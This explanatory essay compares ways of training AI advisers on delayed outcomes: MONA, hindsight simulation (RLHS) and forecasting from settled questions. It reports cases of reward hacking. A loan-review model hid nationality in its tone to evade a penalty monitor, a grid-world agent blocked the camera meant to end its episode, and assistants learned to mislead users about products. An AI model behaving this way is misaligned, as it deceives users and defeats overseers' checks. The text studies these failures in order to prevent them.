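A property lawyer can read the lease's rent-review clause today and predict how the landlord might use it. The developer can reward the model's advice based on such a prediction, made by a person or a simulation, or train the model on old cases whose results are already known. These methods avoid the three-year wait for a reward, but each relies on assumptions that may be wrong.

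### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, set out a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. MONA credits the action only with the reward at its own step and an overseer's approval:

MONA credit for action t = r(t) + approval(t)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The optimization is myopic because nothing that happens after the step can affect the update, as if γ were 0. Any foresight the model learns from these rewards comes from the overseer.

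Suppose the vending model has to choose between a cheap cooling unit and a better one that costs $200 more, and an early failure would cost the business $900. If an overseer gives the cheap unit a 60% chance of failing early, they subtract $540 from its score, and the better unit scores $340 higher. If they put the chance at 10%, they subtract only $90, and the cheap unit scores $110 higher. In both cases the model gets its reward on the day of the purchase, and training doesn't use what happens in the thirteenth month.

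Approval also removes the noise that made the supplier example hard. An overseer who already knows that one supplier is worth 1 more than the other can say so after a single recommendation, without 3,140 trials. But somebody still has to work out which supplier is better.

Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA mainly to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward through a series of steps that its developers wouldn't want. A model trained on the sum of its rewards may take a harmless-looking step now because it makes cheating possible later. Under MONA, that step earns nothing extra unless the overseer approves of it. The model can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, and MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

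### The loan experiment

In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based only on the rewritten version. A second model penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

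With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never incurred the penalty. It had learned to hide the information in its tone. In one example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an otherwise identical English applicant's finances as a cause for concern. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance dropped sharply.

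MONA used the same rewards but didn't pass the score for the final decision back to the rewriting step. The model then reached roughly the best score possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The results were consistent across five training runs for each method.

This is good evidence that cutting off later rewards can prevent a hidden plan, but weak evidence about the value of foresight. The researchers once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the results were qualitatively the same, so the approval seems to have contributed little. The task also took only two steps, with no long delay and no distant harm for an overseer to predict.

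In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues did vary the quality of the approval, by adding random noise to it. An agent in a small grid world had to push one block into a hole, but it could earn more by first blocking the camera that was supposed to end the episode. The researchers could still find a setting that solved the task without blocking the camera, although noisier approval required counting rewards over more steps. Random errors tend to cancel out over many decisions, but a mistaken belief shared by all the overseers would push every update in the same direction.

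### The cost of relying on an overseer

The model gains little from a strategy if the overseer can't see its merits. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer rating moves one at a time would probably have given it a low rating. Silver and Sutton raise the same objection to having experts judge actions before seeing their effects.

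Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. The lawyer may never have thought of asking for a cap on rent increases but can see that it is a good idea. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest that, because training happens before the model is in use, a developer could help overseers by commissioning a research project or opening a prediction market, where people bet on how well an action will turn out. This gives the overseer more knowledge, but it can also allow the cheating to return. In the loan task, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly bet that the final score would be high. The overseer would then approve the rewrite without knowing why it would score well.

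Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. They see it as preparation for models whose plans people can't reliably check. In the lease example, MONA's main attraction is instead that the lawyer's opinion is available in October 2026, before the rent increase happens.

### Simulating the user's decision

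Asking the shopkeeper to rate the advice would be cheaper than hiring a lawyer, but the model's own answer influences that rating. If the model says the clause is harmless, the shopkeeper expects a good outcome and gives it a high score. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary human feedback therefore rewards a model for raising expectations. Their remedy, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the evaluator a simulated outcome first. (Despite the name, it is unrelated to hindsight credit assignment, which estimates an action's influence from real episodes.)

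Training on one piece of advice works as follows:

1. The assistant answers a user's questions.
2. A simulated user decides what to do.
3. A *world model*, here another language model, simulates what happens as a result.
4. An evaluator, who may be a person or a language model, compares two such interactions and says which was better.
5. The assistant learns from these comparisons in the usual way.

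Simulation changes whose forecast determines the feedback. Without it, the evaluator averages over the outcomes that the conversation has led them to expect. The simulation replaces these with outcomes from the world model, and the developer can keep the assistant's claims out of the world model's prompt. If the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the simulated customer may buy it, but the world model's output will still show that it lacks 8K. The world model may make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant can't cause or enlarge them by what it tells the user, and so has no incentive to try.

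The tests used assistants based on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-70B served as both the simulated user and the world model. The assistant could see the facts about three options, while the user had to ask for them. Utility was 0 if the user chose nothing and −1 if the choice lacked the feature the user needed. Otherwise it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

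In the shopping task, training on immediate feedback steadily raised satisfaction while true utility fell. The first two rows of the table give the final results for Llama-2-7B. The other rows come from a study in which 200 people used versions of Llama-3-8B, with 100 people for each kind of training.

| Measure | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users: satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
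| Simulated users: true utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| People: rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| People: rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| People: true utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| People: regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A true utility of −0.71 means at least 71% of the simulated users bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They would have done better by buying nothing, which scores 0. Hindsight training raised the average to 0.18, a large improvement but only slightly better than buying nothing. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern.

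The study with people is stronger evidence because the simulator did not generate their reactions. Before learning the outcome, participants rated the two assistants about equally, so ordinary ratings would not have shown which one was misleading them. However, the purchases were imaginary, and participants found out within minutes whether an item met their needs. The study tests whether simulated hindsight makes an assistant more truthful about facts already available to it, not whether a simulator can predict outcomes years away.

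### When the simulator is consistently wrong

The argument about simulator errors applies to only one kind of deception. The assistant can't change the simulator's forecast, but it can steer the user towards whatever the simulator wrongly rates as best.

Suppose signing the lease earns the shopkeeper $10,000 if the rent stays the same and costs $50,000 if it doubles. The true chance of doubling is 30%, so signing loses $8,000 on average (0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $50,000 = −$8,000). If a simulator uses a 5% chance instead, signing gains $7,000 on average in the simulation. If the assistant explains the clause honestly, the shopkeeper doesn't sign, and the simulated result is $0. If the assistant calls the clause harmless, the shopkeeper signs, and the simulated result averages $7,000. Training therefore rewards the assistant for misleading the shopkeeper, even though the assistant has no influence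 on the simulator.

Errors that average out wouldn't have this effect, because signing would still look worse than walking away. Liang and colleagues repeated the shopping experiment with the smaller assistant's own model as the simulator. This simulator was less accurate, but true utility still reached 0.12. In that task it only had to work out whether an item had a certain feature, so the result doesn't show what happens when a simulator consistently underestimates a risk.

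Liang and colleagues also prove that a long enough simulation captures nearly all of the difference between two ways of advising users. If the simulation covers N steps, the part it leaves out is at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With daily steps and γ set to match an interest rate of 5% a year, that fraction is 95% after one simulated year, 86% after three and 61% after ten. These are worst-case figures, and three simulated years would be enough to include the rent increase. But the formula assumes that every simulated day is right on average. If a simulator has a 2% chance each month of an error that spoils everything after it, it has a 48% chance of getting through three years without one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex processes with several stages will need simulations that adapt to the situation.

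Farquhar and colleagues disagree more fundamentally. They tried a form of simulated hindsight in the loan task, basing approval of each rewrite on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The model again made hidden use of nationality, because the fixed copy responded to the rewrite's tone. They rank six ways of producing approval by safety and put simulation with the AI's own later actions fifth, ahead only of real outcomes. They would rather use foresight and deal with flattery in single answers by other means.

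The two experiments are compatible because they scored outcomes differently. In the shopping task, a better outcome was one the customer wanted. In the loan task, using nationality raised the outcome score, even though the developers were trying to prevent its use. Simulated outcomes therefore help most when people misjudge the advice but would agree on what counts as a good result. The lease is such a case, because nobody wants the rent to double but it is hard to predict whether it will.

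### Training on questions already settled

Past cases don't require a simulator, because their outcomes are on record. The clearest examples come from forecasting. A language model has read almost nothing about events after its training data ends, so a developer in 2026 can ask it to predict an event from 2025 and reward its answer immediately. *OpenForecaster* points out that asking about the real future would mean waiting at least weeks for a useful signal.

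Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, the model read news headlines from before a chosen date and gave a probability p. Its reward was:

reward = −(p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This rewards honesty about uncertainty. If the true chance is q, the expected reward is −q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p², which is highest when p equals q. The squared error is called the Brier score, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

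Standard GRPO worked badly here because it divides by the standard deviation, which makes a group of small errors count as much as a group of large ones and so weakens the penalty for being confidently wrong. Without other safeguards, 39% of the resulting model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, compared with 8% when the researchers left out the division.

The most accurate version used a different algorithm, 100,000 extra computer-generated questions, and seven forecasts for each question. On 1,265 later questions, it had a Brier score of 0.190 (lower is better), compared with 0.215 for the original model and 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1. Polymarket's prices were still clearly more accurate, with a score of 0.151.

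Later work found larger gains. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. On 293 human-written questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times its size scored 0.211. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* reports a gain from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0, which put the trained model level with the best general models in the comparison. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found that improvements in calibration also carried over to subjects outside the training questions.

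Together these results are good evidence that models can learn to forecast from settled questions, but the forecasts cover short periods. In *Future-as-Label* the horizons range from days to several weeks, so these gains don't show that a model can predict what a landlord will do in three years.

### Answers that leak from the future

The results above also depend on the model not having access to the outcome. If it remembers the outcome, training rewards recall and doesn't teach it to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leaks through the material a model is given from leaks through what it learned in pretraining.

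*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports both kinds of leak, along with leaks in the choice of questions. Suppose a developer in 2025 uses the old question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can be known in 2025 only if it is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10% in another, revealed their answers this way. Search engines can leak later information more subtly. A search for "Wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because the ranking reflected what happened later.

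*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work, because models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge is too recent. It proposes splitting the model's reasoning into claims and checking the date of each. *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* notes that search trends and financial data are among the easiest sources to cut off at a given date.

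The effect of leakage is also hard to measure. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines it as the amount by which a test on past events understates the error the model would have without leakage. Comparing the model's error on questions from before and after the end of its training data doesn't isolate this effect, because the model's legitimate information is also more up to date for some periods than others.

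Training can create new leaks of future information. Turtel and colleagues showed their 2025 model each question only once, in order of date, because on a second pass it would already have learned how the questions turned out. Paleka and colleagues point out that this ordering lets the model practise predicting only a short way ahead, because by the time it reaches a question from June, it has learned what happened up to May.

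This is a serious obstacle for ten-year leases. Suppose a developer trains a current model on leases signed in 2016. The model's earlier training text may not mention those particular shops, but it does cover the pandemic that closed many shops in 2020. The model could learn to warn against leases that ran through 2020 without learning anything about rent-review clauses. A model trained only on text from before 2016 would avoid this problem, but it would have much less text to learn from, and its advice to a shopkeeper today would take no account of the last ten years.

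*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet. Every evening the system collects forecasts for the next day, stores them with the model's reasoning, and fills in the rewards 24 hours later. Three small models generally became more accurate over eight days of training. But the system discarded an average of 36% of the questions because no answer was available at the scheduled time. When harm appears late, this would discard the cases the developer most needs. Han and colleagues leave longer delays to future work.

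### The choice nobody made

A forecasting question has the same answer whatever the model predicts, so the developer can score any number of forecasts against one outcome. Advice, however, can change what happens. The record of a past lease shows how things went for a shopkeeper who signed it, but not what would have happened if the shopkeeper had declined.

A model can therefore forecast past cases accurately and still give bad advice. Suppose that ten-year leases lower every shop's chance of surviving five years by 5 percentage points, but that well-funded shops are more likely to sign them:

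| | Short lease | Ten-year lease |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of well-funded shops | 90% | 85% |
| Survival of poorly funded shops | 50% | 45% |
| Share of shops that are well funded | 25% | 90% |
| Overall survival | 60% | 81% |

If the records don't include funding, an accurate forecaster will correctly predict that shops with ten-year leases survive more often. An adviser who relies on that forecast to choose a lease will recommend the worse option to everyone. This is the hidden confounding described earlier, so more records help only if they include each shop's funding or if the leases were assigned at random.

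A model's forecasts can affect the outcome if people act on them. If a popular model predicts that a wholesaler will go bankrupt, shops may stop ordering from the wholesaler and cause the bankruptcy. A reward for accuracy would then reinforce the prediction. Xu and colleagues list this feedback as an open problem.

### Testing the forecasters on old leases

The three approaches fail in different places, so the best choice depends on what the developer can check.

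| Source of the reward | What has to be right | An error that training would reinforce |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval (MONA) | The overseer's forecast for each action | Approving a clause whose danger the overseer doesn't recognise |
| Simulated outcome (RLHS) | The simulated decision, its consequences and their value to the user | Persuading users to take a risk that the simulator underestimates |
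| Past outcome | The dates of all the information, and the comparison between options | Recommending whatever successful people happened to choose |

The lawyer's approval looks most dependable for the rent-review clause, because the lawyer can see the danger in the text. Simulated outcomes suit advice whose effects follow known rules, such as the total cost of a loan. Past cases suit events that recur often and that the advice can't influence.

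Past cases can also test the other two sources. The developer could show the lawyer and the simulator leases from 2016 with the outcomes removed, ask which ones they would approve, and compare their answers with what happened. If 5% of the leases they approve went wrong and 10% of those they reject did, then by the formula from the supplier example, about 430 leases in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. The lawyer would have to judge the wording of each lease without using what they now know about 2020.
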